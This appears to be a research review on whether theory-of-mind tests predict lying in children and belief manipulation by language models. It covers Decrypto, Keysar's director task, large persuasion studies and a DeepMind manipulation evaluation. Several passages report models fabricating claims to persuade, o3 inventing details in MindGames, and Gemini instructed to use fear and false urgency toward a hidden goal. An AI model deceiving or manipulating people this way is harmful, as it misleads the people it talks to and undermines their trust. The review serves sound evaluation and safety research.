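In Decrypto, the interceptor, Eve, first guesses the four secret words from the hints so far. In separate conversations, the experimenters tell her the words and ask what she thought they were beforehand, or what another interceptor would think. They use only the turns on which her original guess was wrong. Eve passes under lenient scoring if she gives any answer other than the true words, and under strict scoring only if she repeats her original guess.

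The other experiment adapts Jean Piaget's three-mountains problem, in which a child describes a scene from someone else's position. After choosing her hints, Alice predicts Eve's guess. If Alice expects Eve to get the code right almost every time, she has probably forgotten that Eve doesn't know the secret words, because the alternative is that she chose hints she expected to fail.

The leading reasoning models at the time did significantly worse on these experiments than older models. A summary of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 compares models' failures to those of children under five.

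The reason isn't clear. Reasoning models may have trouble setting aside the words they have just been told. Part of the difference could come from the method. Strict scoring requires a model to reproduce an answer from a conversation it can't see. Lupu and colleagues reduced the randomness in the answers where a model's settings allowed it, but other models might fail because their guesses change each time. Better guessers are also tested on fewer turns, perhaps those with the most misleading hints.

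These explanations wouldn't excuse a failure under lenient scoring. A model that has just learned the word is "thunder" and reports that it thought so all along has made the same mistake as the child who claims to have expected pencils.

Newer models may have less trouble with this. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pairs of models could independently settle on the same answer, while varying what each player knew about the other's information. Only frontier models handled all the variations. Models failed mainly because they lost track of who knew what, for example by treating private knowledge as shared. Alice makes the same mistake when she assumes that Eve knows the secret words. The games are too different for this result to show that reasoning models have overcome their problem in Decrypto, but it is evidence against the idea that stronger models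 are generally getting worse at tracking what others know.

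## How well story tests predict lying and social skill in people

Psychologists have studied children's lying for more than a century but began looking for the mental abilities behind it only in the past two decades or so, according to *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (Sai, Shang and colleagues, 2021). Much of that work examines whether children who do well on theory-of-mind tests also lie more often or more skillfully.

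### Telling a lie and keeping it up

*Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14. The average correlation between theory of mind and lying was 0.23, which is statistically significant but small. If both abilities follow a bell curve, a child in the top half on theory of mind has about a 57% chance of being in the top half on lying, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

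That average covers understanding lies, lying when an experimenter prompts it, lying spontaneously, and keeping a lie going. Theory of mind correlated with all four, most strongly with keeping a lie going and least with lying spontaneously. This makes sense because a child can say "It wasn't me" without thinking much about the listener. To keep the lie going, the child has to work out what the listener will infer from the next remark. The boy who ate his mother's chocolates and then mentioned the nuts failed to do this.

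Children who tell a kind lie, such as saying they like a disappointing present, also have to keep it up, for example by adding "I like how soft it is." *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which primary-school children who did better on second-order false-belief tasks were better at maintaining such lies. Their scores were not significantly linked to whether they told one at all.

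Lee and Imuta found that scores on first-order tests were more strongly linked to lying than scores on second-order tests, even though maintaining a lie seems to require second-order reasoning. The children's ages may explain this, because researchers mostly give second-order tests to schoolchildren, nearly all of whom can already lie.

Poor measurement may also hide part of the link. If a test's reliability is the correlation between two sittings of it, then

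observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

If the theory-of-mind tests and the measures of lying each had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.23 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.46. But predictions of lying based only on a child's test score would still be limited by the observed correlation of 0.23.

The false-belief task itself does worse in a study that followed children over time. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. The children's understanding that people want different things predicted how their lying developed, as did their understanding that someone who hasn't seen a thing doesn't know about it and their inhibitory control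 (the ability to hold back an automatic response), but their understanding of false beliefs did not. The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a weak effect, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to predict deception from the Sally and Anne story. Lying also predicted later gains in one part of theory of mind, so children may learn about other minds partly by trying to fool people.

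### Teaching honest children about minds

Correlations can't show whether theory of mind causes lying, so Ding and colleagues ran an experiment, described in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). Children hid a sweet under one of two cups, and an experimenter asked where it was. A child who pointed to the wrong cup kept the sweet. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* reports that the experiment began with 42 three-year-olds who had never lied in ten rounds. The researchers randomly assigned some to learn about mental states and the rest to learn about physical concepts.

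Children in the trained group began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. The other group was significantly less inclined to lie. But Gao and colleagues point out that both groups lied more and more over six days of testing, although the trained group still lied more. Children lost a sweet every time they told the truth, which evidently taught them to lie even without the training.

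Gao and colleagues ran a similar study of white lies in older children. They recruited 115 nine- and ten-year-olds, excluded 35 who already lied politely about a disappointing gift, and lost another 14 during the study. The remaining 66 had four weekly reading sessions. One group discussed stories about misunderstanding, persuasion, double bluff and jokes, including what a character could say to change another's mind. The other group read stories about physical events.

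Two weeks after the sessions ended, the first group was more likely to lie about the gift, but the effect had faded after six months. Each group had its own teacher, so differences between the teachers could explain some of the result.

The effect that Ding and colleagues found is compatible with a correlation of only 0.23. Teaching a child that people can hold false beliefs may have a large effect if the child doesn't know it yet, and very little once everyone in the group does. A test of that knowledge would then identify the children who can't deceive but wouldn't rank those who can, as the questions in NCP-ExploreToM did with language models. Ding and colleagues also measured whether children lied in a game that required only one false answer at a time, so their result is little evidence of how well a child would keep up a lie under questioning.

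### Forgetting what a partner can't see

*Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* notes that adults have little trouble with tests of whether they understand other people's perspectives, but vary a lot in how much they use that understanding in conversation.

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Boaz Keysar. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (Keysar, Barr and colleagues, 2000), two people sat on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots holding everyday objects. One, the director, told the other, the participant, which objects to move. The director was secretly a research assistant following a script, and couldn't see into some of the slots. In one round, the participant could see three candles, but the director couldn't see the smallest. When the director asked for "the small candle", he had to mean the smaller of the two he could see.

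Participants reached for the hidden object in 23% of such trials. They moved it in 17% and stopped themselves in the other 6%. In control trials, where the slot held an irrelevant object such as a toy monkey, they never reached for it. Even when participants chose the right object, the hidden candle slowed them down. In a second experiment, participants placed the hidden objects in the slots themselves, so they almost certainly knew that the director couldn't see them. They still reached for the hidden objects 20% of the time.

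Keysar, Shuhong Lin and Dale Barr repeated the exercise in 2003 with four critical instructions per person. According to Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, 71% of participants tried to move a hidden object at least once, and 46% did so at least twice. Keysar concluded that people start from their own point of view and correct for the other person's only with effort.

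Other psychologists blamed the design. Daphna Heller and colleagues objected that the hidden object often matched the director's words better than the intended object did. For instance, "the tape" more naturally refers to a hidden roll of tape than to a cassette. Joy Hanna and colleagues thought the set-up unnatural, because people usually build shared knowledge gradually as they talk.

Hawkins and Goodman added that real speakers wouldn't talk like the script, because a director who knows that some slots are out of sight will tend to be more specific. Listeners may count on that. They reran the 2003 experiment online with volunteers as directors, first making the directors send the scripted instructions and then letting them write their own. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018) did the same with 116 pairs in *The division of labor in communication*.

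| Experiment | Director's words | Attempts to move the hidden object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003 | scripted | 30 |
| Hawkins and Goodman | scripted | 43 |
| Hawkins and Goodman | their own | 24 |
| Hawkins and colleagues | scripted | 51 |
| Hawkins and colleagues | their own | 20 |

In the larger experiment, free choice of words cut errors by more than half. Listeners also improved with practice, as errors across both conditions fell from 43% on the first critical instruction to 30% on the fourth.

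The 2018 account of the apparent failures is more convincing than the one Hawkins and Goodman gave in 2016. In the 2018 account, perspective-taking takes effort, so listeners do less of it when they expect the speaker to do more, and then adjust if the speaker does less than expected. In 2016 Hawkins and Goodman argued that the failures were really successes, because they came from sensible expectations about how directors speak. That goes too far, because such expectations explain only why a listener might stop checking what the director can see. A listener who did check would rule out the hidden tape however vague the instruction was.

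Evidence also suggests that the difficulty relates specifically to other people's perspectives. *Error rate on the director's task* (Legg, Olivier and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which people made more errors when they had to infer what someone else saw than when they followed a rule.

The error rate still depends heavily on the details of the task. When Hawkins and colleagues used a smaller grid of simple coloured shapes, listeners hardly ever chose the hidden object, even after vague instructions. *Perspective-taking across cultures* found Taiwanese adults as egocentric as British ones, whereas earlier research had found no such errors. The paper attributes the difference to the earlier instructions, which made no sense unless the listener considered the director's view and so probably prompted people to consider it.

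A near-perfect score on questions about what the director can see would have predicted these adults' behaviour poorly, and so would a single interactive test. People looked much worse at perspective-taking with a scripted partner than with an ordinary one. The scripted bot in MindGames similarly made o3 look like a poor persuader.

### Tests that don't agree with each other

If theory of mind were one ability, people who did well on one test of it should tend to do well on others. Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a range of tests to preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults. The measures were not related in any of the three groups, according to *Lab Paper Accepted!*, a Texas State University announcement from Warnell's laboratory. Among the younger children, scores on false-belief tasks had no significant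 association with understanding hidden emotions, recognising a faux pas or reading feelings from pictures of eyes, according to *Advanced scaling and modeling of children’s theory of mind competencies*, by Osterhaus, Kristen-Antonow and colleagues.

Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, found slightly more agreement between tests in a study of 207 adults, most of them about 19. The links between tests were statistically significant after the researchers allowed for other factors, but mostly very weak. The strongest was between higher-order false-belief questions and the Strange Stories, in which people explain why characters say things they don't literally mean. The researchers suggest that both require taking another person's perspective. Part of the reason could also be that both involve answering questions about a story.

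Weak agreement between tests doesn't prove that they measure separate abilities. Tests of the same ability correlate weakly if they are unreliable or if nearly everyone gets full marks. The tests may also partly measure general cognitive ability, a possibility Navarro (2022) raises in *What is theory of mind?* In any of these cases, it is risky to treat a score on one test as a person's "theory of mind" and expect it to predict something as different as lying to a suspicious parent.

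### Taking part and watching

In *Toward a second-person neuroscience*, Schilbach, Timmermans and colleagues (2013) argue that the problem starts with having participants watch. They say most brain-imaging studies of social understanding use "isolation paradigms", in which a participant observes other people or thinks about them but never interacts with them. They quote the psychologist Ulric Neisser's earlier complaint that such an onlooker "never tests his judgments in action or interaction".

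Schilbach and colleagues claim that understanding someone is fundamentally different when we are emotionally engaged with them, and when we are interacting with them. Either can happen without the other. A sad film engages a viewer who can't affect what happens, while someone hurriedly buying a bus ticket interacts with the cashier and feels very little. In an interaction, each person responds to the other's responses. Schilbach and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from brain imaging and physiology that this exchange makes a large difference to what the brain does.

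The journal printed 28 commentaries with the article. Cummins, in *Social cognition is not a special case*, praises the approach but thinks the neglect extends well beyond social understanding. Longo and Tsakiris (2013), in *Merging second-person and first-person neuroscience*, want to connect the approach with research on how people experience themselves. Another reply includes the objection that it isn't enough to say a baby's early emotional exchanges "pave the way" for later understanding without explaining how.

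Even if Schilbach and colleagues are right, a test of how well people understand social interactions they watch could still predict how well they take part in them, because two activities can use the brain differently and still both depend on, for example, attention or intelligence. The weak correlations with lying and Keysar's findings about listeners are therefore stronger evidence against relying on story tests than the brain scans are.

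### From children to language models

The correlation of 0.23 doesn't apply to language models, because correlations depend on who takes the tests. Children differ in self-control as well as in what they understand, and a three-year-old who wants to keep the sweet has to resist pointing at the right cup. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* criticises researchers for treating scores as evidence of social ability without measuring how much self-control and memory a task demands. A model doesn't have to resist pointing, and it can reread the whole conversation. But its training may have made it less likely to lie, which would weaken the link between what it understands and what it does.

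The same story can also measure something different in a model. GPT-3.5 may have learned the answer from thousands of similar stories, whereas a four-year-old hasn't. Evidence that a task works for children therefore doesn't show that it works for models.

People and models may make similar mistakes for different reasons. Keysar's listeners acted as if the director could see the hidden candle, and some models playing Decrypto acted as if the interceptor knew the secret words. People seem to make this mistake partly to save effort, and they made it less often as they got used to their partner. Experimenters would have to test whether models also improve over a conversation.

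Schilbach and colleagues describe two differences, emotional engagement and interaction. Only interaction has an obvious counterpart in a language model. Whether or not the model feels anything, its next problem depends on how the target answered its last message.

The psychologists' methods apply to language models better than their numerical results do. Experimenters could score a model separately on telling a lie and on maintaining it, as the studies of children do. They could also run Ding and colleagues' experiment with tighter controls than are possible with children, by training one copy of a model on mental states and an identical copy on physical events, then comparing how well each misleads people. They would first have to show that the training had taught the model about beliefs and not just how to pass the test, for instance by trying it on altered stories.

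## Which tests predict real belief manipulation by models

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing how well these tests predict a model's effect on real people's beliefs, whether through deception or honest persuasion. Such a study would score the same models on several tests and measure how far each model changes people's beliefs in conversation. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) calls it an open empirical question how well models' scores carry over to their dealings with people. Psychologists can compare children's scores with other milestones in social development, which models don't have.

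Comparing tests in this way requires many models. Suppose one test truly correlates with belief change at 0.7, another at 0.3, and the two tests correlate with each other at 0.5. A researcher would need about 35 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first two correlations at the usual significance level.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) has already estimated how far 17 models could shift people's political opinions. Researchers could give those models a set of theory-of-mind tests and correlate the scores with persuasion, but they would have to account for model size. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion on a 100-point scale. Any test on which larger models do better would therefore correlate with persuasion, even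 if it did not measure theory of mind. A harder check would be to compare the study's two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be equally large. The August 2024 version shifted opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. This 3.2-point gap is larger than the gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing, so a test that predicts persuasion well should be able to distinguish the two versions.

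### An audit of 113 studies

Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, searched 113 works from 1999 to 2026 for checks of a model's predictions of how a person will respond to a particular message. Anne makes this kind of prediction in her second step, when she works out what each possible remark would do to Sally's beliefs. For a check to qualify, the system or the experimenter had to choose the action, a real person had to respond to it, and the study had to compare the response with a forecast based only on what the system knew when it acted.

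They could classify the main evaluation in 106 of the works:

| What the main evaluation tested | Works |
|---|---|
| What another agent thinks or feels now | 25 |
| Whether the system reached its goal | 40 |
| What followed an action in recorded data | 32 |
| How a person responded to an action that the system or experimenter chose | 9 |

The nine studies in the last row all came from robotics or tutoring, and only two scored a forecast that met the conditions. In one, a tutoring program chose its next step at random, and a model predicted how well the learner would do. In the other, people watched a robot succeed or fail at a task, and a model predicted how much they would trust the robot with different tasks.

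Jiang and Wang also read every experiment in the 25 works that used language models and found none that met all three conditions. Three involved people in the interaction, including SOTOPIA-TOM, which used human role-play as a reference point, but none scored predictions of what a person would do next.

The audit can't show how rare such studies are in general. Both successful cases turned up only in a late search for such studies, so there may be others. One author coded the whole sample knowing the hypothesis, although a second author, working separately, agreed on almost all the important classifications. The sample also leaves out the large persuasion experiments described below, because Jiang and Wang were looking for work on predicting other agents.

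### Recorded moves and chosen moves

The 32 studies of recorded data test predictions of what people did next, but they are an imperfect substitute because people's reasons for choosing a move can also affect the response.

Jiang and Wang's example is a negotiator deciding whether to make a concession. People may concede when they already expect agreement, so a model trained on transcripts can learn that agreement follows concessions without learning whether a concession helps. Suppose that 50 buyers are keen and 50 are reluctant, and that keen buyers accept 80% of the time and reluctant ones 20%, whatever the seller does. The sellers can tell who is keen, and mostly make concessions to those buyers:

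| Seller's move | Keen buyers who accept | Reluctant buyers who accept | All who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a concession | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Repeats the offer | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 16 of 50 (32%) |

In these records, concessions seem to double the chance of a deal, but they have no effect. If the sellers had chosen their moves by coin toss, about half the buyers in each row would have accepted.

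Recorded data give *P*(*Y* | *h*, *a*), the probability of response *Y* when someone made move *a* after conversation *h*. A negotiator choosing a move needs *P*(*Y* | *h*, do(*a*)), the probability of *Y* if the negotiator sets the move to *a*. The two are equal if the transcript records everything that influenced both the move and the response. They can differ if, for example, the buyer sounded keen in a phone call missing from the transcript, and this influenced the move.

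The same problem would affect a model that learned about lying from transcripts. People tend to deny things when somebody already suspects them, so disbelief often follows denials. The model might infer that denials cause suspicion, and its predictions about other recorded conversations would still look accurate.

### The proposed one-turn experiment

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment to test forecasts of chosen moves. They have not run it. It would work as follows.

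1. A person negotiates with a system. At one turn, selected by a rule fixed in advance, the researchers prepare two complete messages, one conceding an item and one repeating the offer with a justification.
2. Before anyone chooses between the messages, three predictors record the probability that the person will accept. One sees only the conversation, one knows only which message the person will get, and one has both.
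3. A coin toss decides which message to send.
4. The researchers record whether the person accepts in the next turn, and score the forecasts.

The score is the Brier score, (*p* − *Y*)², the same squared error that Mirakhor used for suspicions in AmongUs-X. Here *p* is the forecast and *Y* is 1 if the person accepts, and lower is better. Suppose the coin selects the concession and the predictors gave these forecasts:

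| Predictor | Forecast | Score if the person accepts | Score if not | Average if the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Message only | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

A single reply can make the best predictor look the worst, so the researchers would average over many people. They would count the full predictor as successful only if it clearly beat both of the others. Beating the conversation-only predictor would show that knowing which message the person will receive helps, but that could be because concessions work better than justifications on average. Beating the message-only predictor as well would show that the conversation adds useful information about this particular person.

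Even then, good predictions wouldn't guarantee good choices. In the tutoring study, a model got better at predicting learners, but the teaching policy chosen with it got worse. Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and play in their games.

To adapt the experiment to belief manipulation, researchers could ask what the person now believes instead of measuring acceptance, and replace the concession with a misleading remark. However, Jiang and Wang would show participants both messages when asking for their consent. This does little harm in a negotiation, but someone who has read the misleading remark beforehand is unlikely to be misled by it.

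### Raising story scores to see what else improves

Another approach is to improve a model's theory-of-mind scores and see whether it gets better at dealing with people, much as Ding and colleagues taught children about beliefs and then checked whether they lied. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, did this with GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted the models either to anticipate the user's needs or to consider the user's perspective first. They also trained the models on theory-of-mind stories, using worked answers for both and reinforcement learning for Llama alone.

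Most of the gains on story tests were small. On a version of Hi-ToM rewritten in the first person, GPT-4o's score rose from 49% to 51–52%, and Llama's from 34% to 38–39%. The perspective-taking prompt slightly lowered both models' scores on a similar version of ToMi. Only reinforcement learning produced a large gain, raising Llama's ToMi score from 61% to 81%.

No method produced a statistically significant improvement on goal-oriented tasks, in which a simulated user worked with the model on mathematics, physics, moral reasoning, code or editing. On the subject questions, GPT-4o started at 83.2% and ended between 82.6% and 83.4%, depending on the method. Llama started at 71.4% and got slightly worse with all four methods.

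Simulated counselling gave mixed results. Both prompts raised GPT-4o's average rating on one set of conversations from 7.37 to 7.58, a small but significant gain. Llama improved with the perspective-taking prompt, but both kinds of training significantly lowered its ratings for ethical conduct. The gains from the prompts are hard to attribute to theory of mind, because a prompt to think about what the user needs might improve a model's counselling without improving its theory of mind.

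Llama trained with reinforcement learning is the most informative case because its story scores rose by far the most. Its ethics rating fell by 0.35 on one set of counselling conversations and 0.40 on the other, and it did no better on the subject questions. A model can evidently gain 20 points on a story test without becoming more useful.

Gong and colleagues also asked 100 people to discuss a personal problem, such as a breakup or trouble sleeping, and rank anonymous replies from the different versions. Participants showed no clear preference. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement among their rankings was 0.015 for the GPT-4o versions and 0.004 for the Llama ones. The study had enough people to detect agreement of 0.1, so a slight preference could have gone unnoticed. Every version also continued the conversation from the top-ranked reply, so nobody spent a whole conversation with one model,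 and an advantage that builds up over several turns might not have shown.

All of these results measure helpfulness rather than manipulation. Someone seeking advice wants the model to understand them and volunteers a lot of information, whereas the target of a deception may hold back. A model could also become better at misleading people without becoming a better counsellor. The results cover only two base models, so they can't rule out that story scores predict manipulation, but they are a reason not to assume that a model with higher story scores will also do better in conversation.

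### Conversation against a fixed message

The best evidence on how models change beliefs comes from experiments that measured people's opinions before and after a conversation. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 adults in Britain rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes on average with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

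Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by the model. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in the written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more. For both models, the message shifted opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

A test of one-off persuasive messages would therefore underestimate how persuasive these models can be in conversation. The extra effect may not come from understanding the other person, because a nine-minute conversation also contains much more argument than a 200-word message. A fairer comparison would give people a fixed text as long as the conversation, such as a transcript of the model persuading someone else.

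### Knowing the target and piling on facts

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether telling the model about the person made it more persuasive. In the simplest version, the model received the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. In others, the researchers trained models on such information together with age, party and other details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point.

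A benefit of 0.43 points is surprisingly small if persuasion depends on knowing what the target believes. In MindGames, o3 gained far more from such information against the rational bot. But the models in the political conversations could learn a good deal about the target's beliefs as they talked, so the 0.43 points measure only the value of knowing those beliefs in advance.

The instructions had a larger effect. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than telling them only to be persuasive. Two strategies that focus more on the listener did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which fits the argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on questions and personal experience.

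One part of the study comes close to the test that Jiang and Wang want. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change a person's belief. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted score. This made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive, so the predictions must have contained some information about what works. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points.

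The predictor may not have learned much about individuals, though. The replies it chose for the Llama models also contained more factual claims, which seem to persuade people in general. Jiang and Wang's message-only baseline would help to separate the two explanations. If a predictor that had no information about the person chose equally persuasive replies, the gain would have little to do with inferring what that person thinks.

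GPT-4o also shows that persuasion and theory of mind can be only loosely connected. It was among the most persuasive models with people in the 2025 study, but it won at most a fifth of its games in MindGames, even when it could see what the bot knew and wanted. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) found that the model's predictions of people's actions made sense in one setting but were much less accurate in a logically equivalent one.

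### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people who had good reason to do well. Random members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

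The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. They still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's writing speed and message length, which cut its messages from nearly 300 words to about 50.

This suggests that the persuasive effect came from the number of claims rather than insight into the listener. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. No theory-of-mind test has been shown to account for nearly as much.

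The figure looks somewhat better than it should because it comes from group averages, which are of little use for predicting who will persuade a particular person. The restriction also changed more than the number of claims. Shorter messages leave less room for examples and replies to objections, and they give the other person more time to think of counterarguments. But if the number of claims is what matters, a developer could learn more about a model's power to shift political opinions by counting its claims than by giving it the Sally-Anne false-belief test.

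When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### The effect of false claims

A model can argue for a political position with true facts, so persuasion isn't necessarily deception. Both of these studies therefore checked whether the models' claims were accurate. In 2025, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

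False claims might have made these models persuasive, or they might have been a side effect of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information, and found it no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts. This is weak evidence against the first explanation, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Even if false claims do persuade people, such a small increase could hardly have made the model much more persuasive.

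The 2026 contest gives better evidence. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people seemed largely unable to tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. So being false doesn't make a claim less persuasive, which matters most when the facts don't support the persuader's position, because the persuader can invent some that do. o3 did something like this in MindGames when it made up details about kelp and coastal incomes.

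### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

A test might predict what people say they believe without predicting what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade people in Britain to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

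Across the first experiment's 15 conditions (five models, each with three kinds of conversation), the correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, telling models to focus on the issue's facts was one of the best ways to change attitudes, but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.

With 15 conditions, the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.47 and 0.55, so a moderate link remains possible. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation harder to detect. One explanation for the lack of a clear correlation is that attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

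A researcher studying deception must therefore decide which outcome a test should predict. For example, Anne needs Sally to keep searching the basket. Slightly lowering Sally's confidence that Anne has the marble doesn't help Anne if Sally opens the box anyway.

### A laboratory study of harmful manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the study closest to real manipulation. It gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting someone to put more money in a risky fund. The 10,101 participants, from Britain, the United States and India, discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. Another was given only the goal and told not to deceive. A control group read cards that also favoured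 one side.

After the conversation, participants could act on their views, for example by giving up part of their bonus. The supplements and funds were fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

On policy and investments, both versions of the model generally changed beliefs more often than the cards did. The results were weaker on supplements, where the version given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already leaned towards. The supplement cards were written as reviews from a focus group, which may have made them unusually convincing.

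The study also tested whether developers can judge a model's power to manipulate by counting its manipulative tactics, which would let them do without thousands of participants. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained such a tactic when the model had instructions to use them, and 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the two versions changed beliefs about equally often. Counting tactics alone would have made the instructed version look far more dangerous.

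Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs, while those that maligned a group or cast doubt on the listener's surroundings were more likely to. Akbulut and colleagues didn't assign these tactics at random, so the results have the same problem as the concession. The model may have appealed to fear when the person was already resisting, in which case these appeals would look ineffective even if they helped change beliefs.

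Results from one setting were also a poor guide to another. No topic's results strongly predicted those for the other two, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed a significant difference. If a study of real people discussing investments doesn't reliably predict how the same model will do with supplements, a story about a marble is unlikely to. But the study tested only one model, so it can't show whether a test would rank several models correctly.

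### Simulated people as a substitute

Human studies are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use simulated people instead. *SI-Bench* (2025) criticises interactive tests such as SOTOPIA for relying on templated scenarios and simulated partners, which leave out much of how people talk. In a concrete example of the problem, Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

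*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) takes a more direct approach. It gives models arguments that real people have already read and compares the models' reactions with the changes of mind those people confirmed. It covers only a single round of persuasion, so it can't show whether a simulated person would behave realistically over a whole conversation. Moore and colleagues collect belief reports from both real and simulated targets after each turn. Such reports would also improve the large human studies, which mostly compare beliefs at the start and end and so can't show which remark changed someone's mind.

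### The formats compared

The table shows what each format tests and whether its scores have predicted belief change in real people. The steps are the ones in Anne's list.

| Format | Steps sampled | Target | Main confound | Evidence of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed story | predicting a belief or the effect of a remark | a character | familiar plots and shortcuts | None for models. In children, theory-of-mind scores correlate at 0.23 with lying. |
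| Recorded conversation | reading replies, tracking changes | recorded speakers | speakers chose their moves for reasons the transcript may not show | None |
| Acting on an inference | predicting an effect, choosing an action | usually a simple program | planning ability | None. Good prediction can go with poor play. |
| MindGames with the rational bot | all except staying consistent under suspicion | a program that follows rules | the bot ignores rhetoric that works on people | Misleading for o3, which won 6% of hidden games against the bot and 51% against people |
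| Role-play or negotiation between models | potentially all six | another model | unrealistic partners and errors by model judges | None |
| Hidden-role game, scored by wins | potentially all six, though a player can win without them | other models | other players' mistakes, as in half the Secret Mafia games | None |
| Hidden-role game, scored by beliefs | potentially all six | other models | what the other players say | None with people. In AmongUs-X, impostors' ratings correlated at only 0.22 with how far they lowered suspicion. |
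| Conversation with people, beliefs measured before and after | all six together, without separating them | real people | the amount of information | Measures belief change directly, but results vary with the topic and country and may not predict actions |
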